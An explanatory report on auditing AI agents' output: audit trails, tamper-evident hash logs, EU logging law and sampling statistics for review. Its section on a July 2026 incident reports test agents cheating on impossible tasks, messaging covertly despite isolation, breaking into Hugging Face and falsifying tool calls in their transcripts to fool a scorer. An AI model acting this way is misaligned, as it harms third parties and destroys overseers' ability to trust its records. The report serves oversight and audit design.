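| Resolved customer cases | Whether customers stop asking | Blocking access to people, counting silence as success | Low to count, moderate to verify | Days to weeks |
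| Results for users | Benefit in practice | Inflating usage | High, needs a comparison group | Weeks to months |
| Machine-checked proof | Truth of a formal statement | Proving a weaker statement, adding assumptions | High to produce, low to check | Minutes to hours, plus expert reading of the statement |

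## What must be recorded, and can the record be trusted?

An auditor who wants to know how many of last month's 50,000 agent runs went wrong will usually check a sample. The sample can include only recorded runs, so if the logging software lost 2,000 runs, none of them can appear in it, however large it is. Output measures also depend on records, since nobody can calculate a rework rate without knowing which changes the agents made.

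### What an audit trail contains

An audit trail is all the records from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. Suppose that an online shop's customer service agent refunds $400 when the right amount was $40. To find out why, an investigator would need seven kinds of record:

| Record | In the refund case | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Which run it was, and the exact model, instructions and tools in use | Nobody can tell whether an update caused the mistake |
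| Instructions | The shop's standing instructions and the customer's messages, word for word | A bad instruction looks like a bad agent |
| Authority | The rule that allows refunds up to $500, and the manager who set it | Nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its permission |
| Tool calls and outputs | The order lookup, the price it returned and the refund command | Nobody can find the step at which $40 became $400 |
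| Time of each action | When the agent read the price and when it paid | A price change in between goes unnoticed |
| Links between agents | The refund agent started a second agent to look up the order | The wrong price has no traceable origin |
| Final effect | $400 reached the customer's card | A refund that the bank refused looks like one it paid |

A transcript normally covers the instructions, the tool calls and their outputs, but the remaining items often have to come from other sources. For example, a model's name is rarely enough to identify an agent's version, because a company can rewrite the agent's instructions or give it new tools without changing the model. Authority is easy to overlook when agents give one another work. If one agent tells another to issue a refund, the record has to trace the refund back to a person or rule that allowed it.

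Auditing standards do not list what to record about an agent's work, so organisations that use agents will have to decide for themselves. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) has proposed a new definition of audit evidence that takes account of digital information, but it chose general principles over rules for particular technologies.

### Checking in both directions

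Auditors check accounts against source documents in two directions. To test whether recorded events occurred, they start from an entry in the accounts and look for the documents behind it (AccountingTools, *Vouching definition*). To test whether anything is missing, they start from a source document, such as a delivery note, and look for the matching entry (AccountingTools, *Tracing definition*).

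For the online shop, vouching means taking refunds from the agents' log and looking for them in the bank's list of payments. Tracing means taking payments from the bank's list and looking for them in the log. If the agents paid 1,000 refunds but logged only 950, all correctly, an auditor who vouched every entry in the log would find no errors. An auditor who traced a random sample of 100 payments from the bank's list would find, on average, five missing from the log.

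Tracing requires a second list of actions, from a source other than the agents' own log. An auditor can usually find one for payments, emails and merged code, because these leave records in other systems. Such a list is much harder to find for an agent that only reads. If an agent opened a confidential file and did nothing with it, there may be no record outside its transcript, unless the system that stores the file logs who opened it.

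### Why outside evidence counts for more

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. A company that wants to hide a loss can alter its own ledger, but it would need the bank's help to alter the bank's records. An outside source can still make mistakes, but it usually has no reason to make errors that favor the company.

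The standard also gives more weight to evidence that the auditor obtains directly, and to originals than to copies. Auditors who use information that the company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls meant to ensure them. A newer paragraph covers electronic information that the company received from outside and passed on, such as a bank statement in a spreadsheet. Auditors must find out how the company received and stored it, and either test whether the company modified it or test the controls that protect it. According to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), this applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

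An AI agent and the company that uses it can both produce unreliable evidence. An agent's closing message that it has issued a refund is the weakest evidence of the refund. The PCAOB does not accept answers from a company's staff as sufficient on their own, and there is no reason to trust an agent's statements more. A log from the software that runs the agent is better, and a log from the payment system is better still if the agent cannot write to it. The best of these is a list of transactions that the auditor gets from the bank.

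According to the standard, collecting more of the same type of evidence "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence." If a fault in the logging software drops every tenth tool call, reading a thousand transcripts instead of a hundred will not reveal the missing calls.

Outside evidence is only useful if the auditor can match it to the right run. A bank's list shows the amount and time of each payment, but not which of the shop's 300 agents made it. The shop can solve this by having its software attach the run's number to every payment as a reference. The bank then keeps a copy of the number that nobody at the shop can change later.

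### Tamper-evident logs

If a company has to rely on its own log, it can at least make later changes to the log detectable. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash. With a sound hash function, nobody can find two texts that share a hash, so the hash identifies the text.

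A hash chain connects the entries of a log in order. For each new entry, the software hashes the text, joins the result to the previous link and hashes the two together:

linkₙ = H(linkₙ₋₁ followed by H(entryₙ))

Here H is the hash function. Because each link depends on the one before it, changing entry 5 changes link 5 and every link after it. Git, which most software projects use to track their history, links saved changes in much the same way. A developer who rewrites an old change also changes the identifier of every later one, and colleagues with copies can see that the identifiers no longer match.

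Those outside copies are essential because someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate a million later links in seconds, and the new chain will be consistent. If the company sends the latest link to a customer or an auditor every hour, it can't change anything older than an hour without someone being able to prove it.

Checking a single entry in a chain is slow. To show that entry 500,000 belongs to a log of a million, the company must supply the hashes of the half a million entries after it so the auditor can recalculate every link up to the last. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash, the root, is left.

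Take a log of eight entries. To check entry 3, an auditor who already has the root needs the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines it with each of these in turn and compares the result with the root. Three hashes are enough because eight entries make three rounds of pairing. In general, the number needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up:

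| Entries in the log | Hashes needed to check one |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 |

Proving that one entry is in a record of a million takes 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, a common size, the hashes take up only 640 bytes. The company can also give a customer this proof without revealing the text of any other entry.

Both structures detect changes made after the company has sent out a link or a root, but they can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it or an event the software never logged. If the refund agent pays $400 and the log entry gives $40, the hash chain will preserve the $40. A valid proof may even do harm if people take it as confirmation that the entry is true. Which system writes the entry, and whether the agent can influence it, therefore matter most.

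### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research work on site for six days. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for about 30 to 40% of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

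The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

OpenAI's first set had about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. It later supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simpler rule that took the runs of two models that mentioned the message board's address during the week in question. Outsiders can judge such a rule more easily because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of what looks suspicious. The investigators learned only from the larger set that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

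The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for points where an agent had happened to see the time, for instance in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps.

To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the method is over long stretches without one. Recording a timestamp with each action would have taken a few bytes and made these estimates unnecessary.

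### Testing the record for gaps

The message board gave the investigators a second list, so they could start with the messages and check whether the transcripts recorded them. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and searched the transcripts for the action that had created each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, they found the agent that was probably or clearly responsible, but not the action. For one, they found neither.

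Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it. The transcripts captured less because most were missing a small part of the run. Some stopped early, and others had lost recent activity when the agent's computing environment was reset. By a separate estimate, these resets removed 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. With only 100 messages, the share traceable to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

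The test also covers only what agents posted on that board, so it would miss an agent that read messages without writing any. Some agents used other channels too, though the investigators believe these carried a small minority of the communication.

Hugging Face had its own list of the agents' actions. Its forensic analysis counted about 17,600 over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A sample of those actions would be a stronger test of OpenAI's transcripts because it would come from a different company. Even this source would need some care, because the agents had run their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

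Outside records are also poor evidence of why something happened. Before the investigation, The Decoder reported that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions. The transcripts pointed to a different main motive. In an automated classification of 100 agents that joined the attack, about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work. The investigators had no time to check this classification closely, but it could not have been made from a server log.

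### Records that were false from the start

At least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript did not match what the agent did or what the tool returned. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers. The investigators found almost no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

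All the falsified calls the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. That is only partly reassuring, because a careful falsification would be harder to find. The search also missed several cases the investigators knew about from other evidence, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%. Some agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts. The investigators found no successful attempts but could not rule them out.

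A hash chain would have helped against deletion and rewriting, but not against the falsified calls, which were already wrong when they entered the log. To catch those, an auditor has to compare the log with a source that the agent could not influence, such as the records of the system that received the command. In this incident, the agents' written reasoning also helped, because they often discussed the falsification openly there. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read it. Future agents may not assume this, so an organisation should not rely on their reasoning to reveal falsification.

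The 7% is a poor guide to ordinary agents. It comes from runs that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the message board, and many of those runs had impossible tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But falsified records have appeared in other cases too. The Decoder notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, some involving invented results or attempts to hide evidence.

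The incident also shows that a company can keep records without reading them. OpenAI took at least a week after the first troubling behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Keeping records as output grows

The text of agents' work takes little space to store if the software saves each message only once. In the earlier example of a 60-round task, the model processed about 3.7 million tokens, most of them repeated from earlier rounds. A log that saved every request in full would contain all 3.7 million, while one that saved each message once would contain at most 138,000, or about half a megabyte. At 10,000 such runs a day, six months of these smaller logs would come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk.

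Reading the logs costs far more. AI agents did most of the reading for Wijk and colleagues, who estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of model time in six days. That is about $300 per transcript, though the total also covered work on the message board. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so shorter ones would cost much less to read, but a company with 10,000 runs a day could not examine all of them this closely.

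Logs can also be full of entries that mean little on their own. In the copy of the message board, 87% of the roughly 1.2 million entries were fragments of about 6,000 files that agents had split to fit a length limit, so a random sample would have been mostly fragments. Before sampling, somebody has to group the entries into units that a person can judge, such as a message, a refund or a pull request.

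Instructions, permissions, tool calls, errors and changes to outside systems are worth keeping in full, since they take up little space and nobody can recreate them later. The log doesn't always need a copy of bulky material. If an agent reads a 200-page manual that the company stores anyway, the manual's hash and location are enough. An auditor can later use the hash to confirm that the stored copy is the one the agent read. But if the agent reads a web page that may change, the log needs the text itself.

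Summaries are useful for finding the right run, but they are a poor substitute for its full record. Whoever writes a summary decides what matters before anyone knows what went wrong. In the refund case, a summary might mention the $400 payment and leave out the order lookup that returned the wrong price. If the agent writes the summary, the company is also relying on the agent's own account of its work.

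A company will eventually want to delete old transcripts. If it keeps only the runs that somebody flagged as suspicious, nobody could later estimate how often ordinary runs went wrong. It should therefore also keep a random sample of all runs in full, chosen before anyone knows how they turned out.

### Privacy

Full transcripts are a privacy risk because agents read so much. A transcript from the online shop may contain customers' addresses and complaints, and one from a coding agent may contain passwords. Transcripts also reveal how employees work, including the wording of their instructions. Amazon's staff already suspected that managers were watching their token counts, which reveal far less than transcripts do.

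Software can remove passwords before it writes an entry, and the company can restrict who may open transcripts and log each time someone does. The company can also delete a customer's text without breaking the tamper-evident log. The chain described above uses the hash of each entry, so the links will still match if the company keeps the hash. Someone could recover a deleted phone number by hashing every possible number and seeing which one matches, so the software should add a long random string to each entry before hashing it, and delete that string along with the text.

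After a company deletes an entry, nobody can check it against what happened. Companies have to weigh that loss against the privacy of the people in the transcripts. A shop, for example, may reasonably keep the amount and time of a refund for years but the conversation for only a few months.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on what must be recorded, though they do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, which include AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent would not.

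artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the basic duty, which is that high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. These must log when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For everything else, as the appliedAI Institute points out, the Act does not specify what data to record. Article 12 doesn't mention protection against tampering either.

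Two further articles set how long companies must keep the logs. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* covers providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, which use it. Both must keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise. A company that rents an agent may hold very few of the agent's logs, so it should agree in the contract which logs the provider will keep and hand over.

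*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain any data it needs to check compliance.

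Six months is short for some kinds of work. If an agent introduces a fault in January that first causes trouble in September, a company that kept the transcript only for the legal minimum will have deleted it in July. Companies can choose a better period by checking their repair history for how long faults usually take to appear, then keeping full records at least that long.

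## How many items must be reviewed as output grows?

A company with full records of its agents' work still has to decide how much of that work people should check. If output rises from 1,000 items a month to 100,000, the same reviewers cannot read everything. Auditors have long had this problem with invoices and payments, and they usually solve it by audit sampling, which PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as examining fewer than all the items to evaluate the whole. The sample hardly needs to grow with output if the company can tolerate a fixed share of faulty items, but it has to grow as fast as output if the company can tolerate only a fixed number of them.

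### The size of a clean sample

The calculation starts from a tolerable error rate, the highest share of faulty items the reviewer will accept. Suppose it is 5%. If 5% of items are faulty, an item drawn at random has a 95% chance of being good. The chance that two are both good is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance that 59 are all good is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the error rate were 5% or higher, a reviewer who checked 59 random items would therefore find no faults less than one time in 20. So a reviewer who finds none can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

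For any tolerable rate p, the chance that n items are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Tolerable error rate | Items to review, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are all close to three divided by the rate, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. Aslam, Popa and Rivest call this the rule of three in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*. As they put it, the sample should be large enough that one would expect three faulty items in it if the error rate were at the limit.

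Auditors review a similar number of items. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the error rate is probably below 5%, while two or more errors may make the risk of a higher rate unacceptable. After even one error in 59 items, a reviewer can rule out only error rates above 7.8%.

The 95% is how often the method works, not the chance that a particular month's output is acceptable. That chance also depends on how good the agents' work usually is.

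A small sample supports only a weak conclusion, even if it contains no errors. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system of agents that screens research papers and extracts their results for a continually updated review. A separate agent audited the extraction step on a random sample of 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. By the formula, finding no errors in 30 papers rules out only error rates above about 10%. A system that got one paper in twenty wrong would still produce an error-free sample of 30 more than a fifth of the time.

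The formula also assumes that the reviewer will recognise a faulty item on seeing it, that the reviewer can judge each item without the others, and that nobody has arranged the errors to avoid the sample.

An agent's work can't always be split into items that can be reviewed separately. If an agent makes 40 changes to a program, each may look correct while the combination fails. This has happened with features built by agents, which passed their tests individually but failed when used together. In such cases the item to sample is the finished feature, because a reviewer cannot properly judge each change on its own.

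### A tolerable share or a tolerable number

The formula does not contain the total number of items. Aslam and colleagues compare the problem to well-mixed sand in which a small fraction of the grains are black. A handful is enough to find a black grain, whether it comes from a cup or a beach. The PCAOB likewise notes that the total number of items has virtually no effect on the sample size unless that total is very small.

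The picture changes if the company cares about the number of faulty items. Suppose it wants to be 95% sure of finding at least one if there are ten. Out of 1,000 items, ten faulty ones make up 1%, but out of 100,000 they make up only 0.01%, so a handful of items would almost certainly miss them all. If N is the total and b is the number of faulty items the company wants to rule out, Aslam and colleagues recommend this formula, which allows for the fact that nobody reviews the same item twice:

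n = (N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/b))

The table uses it to compare a company that wants to rule out an error rate of 1% with one that wants to rule out ten faulty items:

| Items produced | Reviews to rule out a 1% error rate | Share reviewed | Reviews to rule out ten faulty items | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% | 2,588 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% | 25,886 | 26% |
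| 1,000,000 | 299 | 0.03% | 258,865 | 26% |

If a company reviews 26% of its output, each faulty item has a 74% chance of escaping review. The chance that all ten faulty items escape is roughly 0.74¹⁰, or 5%, however large the total output. At the same 5% risk, ruling out five faulty items requires reviewing 45% of the output, and ruling out even one requires reviewing 95%.

With the small samples on the left of the table, the company accepts more faulty items as it grows. A 1% fault rate means ten faulty items in 1,000, but 10,000 in a million. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If an agent drafts product descriptions and 1% contain a clumsy sentence, the harm probably grows no faster than sales. If a faulty item exposes customers' passwords, ten such items do as much damage in a large company as in a small one.

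Election auditors can derive a tolerable number from its consequences. In an example from Aslam and colleagues, a candidate wins by 1% of the vote in a county with 400 precincts. If nobody could safely alter more than a fifth of the votes in any precinct, a cheat would have had to alter at least ten precincts to change the winner. Officials therefore need to check 103 precincts to rule out ten bad ones. Similarly, if an online shop can afford to lose $5,000 a month to wrong refunds, and a typical wrong refund costs $500, its tolerable number is ten a month.

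Many companies will fall somewhere between the two rules. The sample, by the rule of three, is about three times the total number of items, divided by the tolerable number. If output grows a hundredfold, from 10,000 items to a million, and the company lets the tolerable number grow tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the sample also grows tenfold, from about 300 to about 3,000.

A flat rule, such as "review 1% of everything", requires too few reviews when output is small and more than necessary when it is large. Aslam and colleagues point out that California required a 1% audit of votes and that such rules have no general statistical justification. If ten of 1,000 items are faulty, a 1% rule means ten reviews, with only about a 10% chance of finding any of the faulty items. With a million items, it means 10,000 reviews, more than 30 times as many as the company needs to rule out an error rate of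 1%.

The number of reviews also depends on how many separate conclusions a company wants to draw. An error-free sample of 299 items from all of its agents isn't reliable evidence about the agents in its legal department, which may have contributed only three of those items. To rule out a 1% error rate separately for 20 departments, the company needs a sample of up to 299 items from each, or as many as 5,980 reviews in total. It also needs new samples after it changes the model, because the old ones came from agents it no longer uses. Companies that expand their use of agents usually give them new kinds of work as well, so they may need more reviews even if the error rate they tolerate stays the same.

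A sample this small also does almost nothing to improve the output. If 1,000 of 100,000 items are faulty, a random sample of 299 will contain about three of them, and the rest will go to customers. The sample shows whether the agents' work is good enough to use. If it isn't, the company has to improve the agents or review far more of what they produce.

### Random items and suspicious items

Reviewers often use risk-based selection, which means choosing items that seem more likely to be wrong or would be more harmful if they were. This finds more errors per hour than random sampling, but the results can't be generalized to the items they didn't review.

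AI companies monitor their own agents this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by Apollo Research, collects the figures that companies have published about their internal agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. AI filters and summarises these further, and people then read about 50 of them. The flag rate implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in a million or fewer.

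A random sample can be informative even if it is a tiny share of the total. If Anthropic drew 299 transcripts at random each week and found nothing wrong, it could rule out a 1% rate of bad transcripts whether the total was 50 million or 100 million. That would take about six times as much reading as people do now. But 1% of 50 million is 500,000 transcripts, which would be alarming if the fault were serious. Ruling out 5,000 bad transcripts a week would take about 30,000 reviews.

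The more important limitation is that Anthropic does not choose the 50 at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often the monitor misses a problem in the millions of transcripts it does not flag. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, calls it incorrect to project results from hand-picked items to items the auditor did not test.

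GAO allows auditors to hand-pick some items and sample the rest at random. This would suit agents' work well. A company's reviewers could spend most of their time on flagged transcripts, where they are most likely to find serious problems, and the rest on a random sample of the other transcripts. The random sample would rarely include a very rare or deliberately hidden act, but it would reveal common faults that the monitor misses.

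### Reviewers who miss errors

So far the reviewer has caught every fault. Real reviewers don't, and the PCAOB warns that auditors can overlook an error in a document even if they examine every document there is. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of truly faulty items that the reviewer catches. If the error rate is p and the sensitivity is s, a randomly drawn item is both faulty and caught with a chance of s × p, so the formula becomes:

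n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s × p)

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning to plan a study of whether transcripts could reveal flaws in the benchmarks used to test agents. In one benchmark, for example, agents were supposed to run some programs and report what the resulting chart showed, but they could read the answer in the code that drew the chart.

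People read some of the transcripts. Scanners, which are language models instructed to look for one type of flaw, read many more. Mohl and colleagues assumed that people would catch 80% of the flaws and scanners 50%. To rule out a flaw that affects 5% of a benchmark's transcripts, they therefore planned on about 75 clean transcripts for people and about 120 for scanners (the formula gives 74 and 119).

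(For a rate of 2.5%, the study gives 99 transcripts for a perfect reviewer and 199 for a scanner that catches half the flaws. Those figures fit a rate of 3%. At 2.5% the formula gives 119 and 239.)

When Mohl and colleagues compared the scanners with human reviewers, the sensitivity of a single scanner ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the type of flaw. The lowest figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 46%, because people had confirmed only ten flaws of that type. The range still has a large effect on how much a company would need to review:

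| Sensitivity | Reviews to rule out a 5% error rate | Reviews to rule out a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 |
| 93% | 63 | 321 |
| 80% | 74 | 373 |
| 50% | 119 | 598 |
| 17% | 351 | 1,761 |

Halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the number of items that must be reviewed. A company can therefore make up for a careless reviewer who misses faults at random by reviewing more items, but not for a reviewer who never recognises a certain kind of fault. If a reviewer does not know that a contract needs a clause on data protection, the sensitivity for that fault is zero, and reading ten times as many contracts will not help. A reviewer with an average sensitivity of 80% may still have several such gaps. Somebody also has to measure the sensitivity, which takes many items with known faults.

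False alarms cause the opposite problem. If a reviewer wrongly reports 2% of good items as faulty, a sample of 299 will produce about six false alarms and will almost never look clean. Mohl and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that someone confirms every reported flaw before it counts. Confirming six reports takes little time, but if a scanner flags a tenth of all transcripts, its false alarms could take up most of the reviewers' day.

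### Errors that come in clusters

Items from the same agent run tend to be right or wrong together. An agent that misreads its instructions may repeat the mistake in everything it produces afterwards. Reviewing a second item from the same run therefore tends to add little information, whether the first was good or faulty.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by a factor:

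1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items sampled from each run, and ρ measures how alike items in the same run are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different runs, and 1 if every run is either entirely good or entirely faulty.

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 items, ten from each of 30 runs, and ρ is 0.5. Dividing 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, shows that the sample provides about as much information as 55 independent items. If all 300 are good, the reviewer can rule out error rates above about 5%, whereas 300 independent items would rule out rates above about 1%. The sample would be equivalent to about 158 independent items if ρ were 0.1, and to 30, one for each run, if ρ were 1.

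For Cognition's estimates of human hours, ρ was 0.58, so a hundred sessions from one engineer provide less information than two sessions from different engineers.

Reviewers can avoid most of the loss by taking fewer items from each run, but they then spend more preparation time per item, because they have to understand what a run was about before judging anything in it. If understanding a run takes ten minutes and checking an item takes two, reviewing ten items from each of 30 runs takes 15 hours. Reviewing one item from each of 55 runs provides about as much information and takes 11 hours. With a lower ρ or longer preparation, checking several items per run would make sense.

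Errors are more likely to cluster when agents are built on one model, because they share its weaknesses. In an office with 50 clerks, perhaps two believe that every supplier writes the day before the month. If one of 500 agents with the same model and instructions makes that mistake, the others probably will too, and every invoice from an American supplier may get the wrong due date. Mohl and colleagues saw a similar pattern in benchmarks. In their development data, every transcript from the easy version of one benchmark contained at least a potential case of access to the answers, because each task came with all the code. Most of the other benchmarks had very few cases.

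Mohl and colleagues suggest that treating very similar transcripts as independent may make their margins of error too wide. When several transcripts come from the same cluster, the correction implies that the true margins are wider still, because similar transcripts contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

If a company draws its sample at random from all of last month's items, the sample will measure last month's error rate correctly even if a shared fault caused every error. With 300 items from 10,000 equally large runs, very few will come from the same run, so the factor will be close to 1. But the sample is less reliable for predicting next month's error rate. If the fault affects only invoices from American suppliers, and these rise from 1% of all invoices last month to 30% next month, the error rate could rise thirtyfold without any change in the agents. A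 change in the mix of work would usually have a much smaller effect on the error rate of a staff of clerks who make different mistakes.

### Sampling in proportion to value

A random sample of items gives a $5 refund the same chance of review as a $5,000 refund. If the company cares about the money it could lose, it can sample dollars instead, which auditors call monetary unit sampling. They imagine all the dollars in a list of payments laid end to end, pick dollars at a regular interval from a random starting point, and review every payment that contains a chosen dollar.

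Suppose that an agent has paid six refunds worth $4,000 in total, and the interval is $1,000. If the random start is dollar 300, the auditor picks dollars 300, 1,300, 2,300 and 3,300:

| Refund | Amount | Dollars it covers | Chance of selection | Contains a chosen dollar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | 1 to 40 | 4% | No |
| B | $900 | 41 to 940 | 90% | Yes, dollar 300 |
| C | $60 | 941 to 1,000 | 6% | No |
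| D | $2,500 | 1,001 to 3,500 | Certain | Yes, dollars 1,300, 2,300 and 3,300 |
| E | $100 | 3,501 to 3,600 | 10% | No |
| F | $400 | 3,601 to 4,000 | 40% | No |

The auditor reviews two of the six refunds, which make up 85% of the money. Any refund at least as large as the sampling interval is certain to be selected. This fits the PCAOB standard, which says auditors should individually examine items for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, such as an item whose error alone could exceed the tolerable amount.

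The sample sizes for items also apply to dollars. If a shop's agents pay $3 million in refunds a month and the shop wants to rule out overpayments of 1%, or $30,000, it needs to sample about 300 of those dollars, one in every $10,000, and review the refunds that contain them. If those refunds are all correct, the shop can be 95% confident that its overpayments total less than $30,000.

An auditor who finds errors must use them to estimate the error in the money that nobody checked. GAO gives an example with an interval of $300,000 and two errors. The first is $50,000 in an item of $500,000. That item was certain to be selected because it is larger than the interval, so it represents only itself and the error counts as $50,000. The second is $100 in an item of $1,000. The auditor found it through one selected dollar that represents $300,000, and since 10% of the item was wrong, the error counts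 as 10% of $300,000, or $30,000. The total projected error is $80,000, compared with the $50,100 the auditor found.

Monetary unit sampling guards against agents splitting transactions to avoid review. If a company reviews every refund above $500, an agent could escape review by splitting a $5,000 refund into ten of $500. Under monetary unit sampling, the ten refunds contain the same number of dollars as the original, so the auditor is no less likely to pick one of the ten.

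The method is much worse at finding amounts that are too small. If the agent paid $40 for a refund that should have been $400, that refund is a tenth as likely to be selected as it would have been at the correct amount, and a refund the agent never paid cannot be selected. To find such errors, the auditor has to trace from a second list, such as customers' refund requests. GAO also limits the method to cases where the auditor knows the amount of each item and expects few errors. Its auditors use the method when they expect errors in no more than 10% of the sampled units, and a different one when they expect more than 30%.

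Most work done by agents has no price. A company could still select pull requests in proportion to something else, such as the number of customers who use the affected part of the program. That would direct reviewers towards the changes that could do the most harm. But the conclusion would then be about customers affected, and its accuracy would depend on how well the company had estimated the number of customers who use each part.

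### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Reviewers often use a sample to make a decision, such as whether to merge 5,000 files that agents converted overnight. Factories faced a similar decision with deliveries of parts. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) describes an economical way to judge each batch from a supplier separately, now called acceptance sampling. The buyer decides in advance how many items to check and how many faulty ones to allow, then accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result.

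A rule that allows no faulty items protects the buyer but rejects a lot of good work. If 1% of the files are faulty and the company can tolerate 5%, it ought to accept the batch. But a sample of 59 will contain at least one faulty file 45% of the time. Larger samples that allow a few errors make better decisions, as the chances of accepting a large batch show:

| True error rate | Check 59, allow none | Check 93, allow one | Check 181, allow four |
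|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 96% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three plans accept a batch with 5% faulty files only about one time in 20, but they differ in how often they accept good batches. Engineers call a plot of the chance of acceptance against the true error rate an operating characteristic curve. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that buyers prefer a steep curve, which separates good batches from bad ones more sharply, and that only checking every item would separate them perfectly.

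The cheapest plan depends on the cost of rejecting a batch. If the agents can redo a batch for a few dollars, rejecting 45% of the good ones may not matter. If people have to check all 5,000 files after a rejection, it is worth doing 122 extra reviews to reject fewer good batches.

The company must choose the plan before it looks at the results and, as with hidden tests, must not allow repeated attempts on the same batch. Allowing five samples of 59 would raise the chance of accepting a batch with 5% faulty files from 5% to 22%. The company can sample again after the agents redo the work, because the new sample then comes from a new batch.

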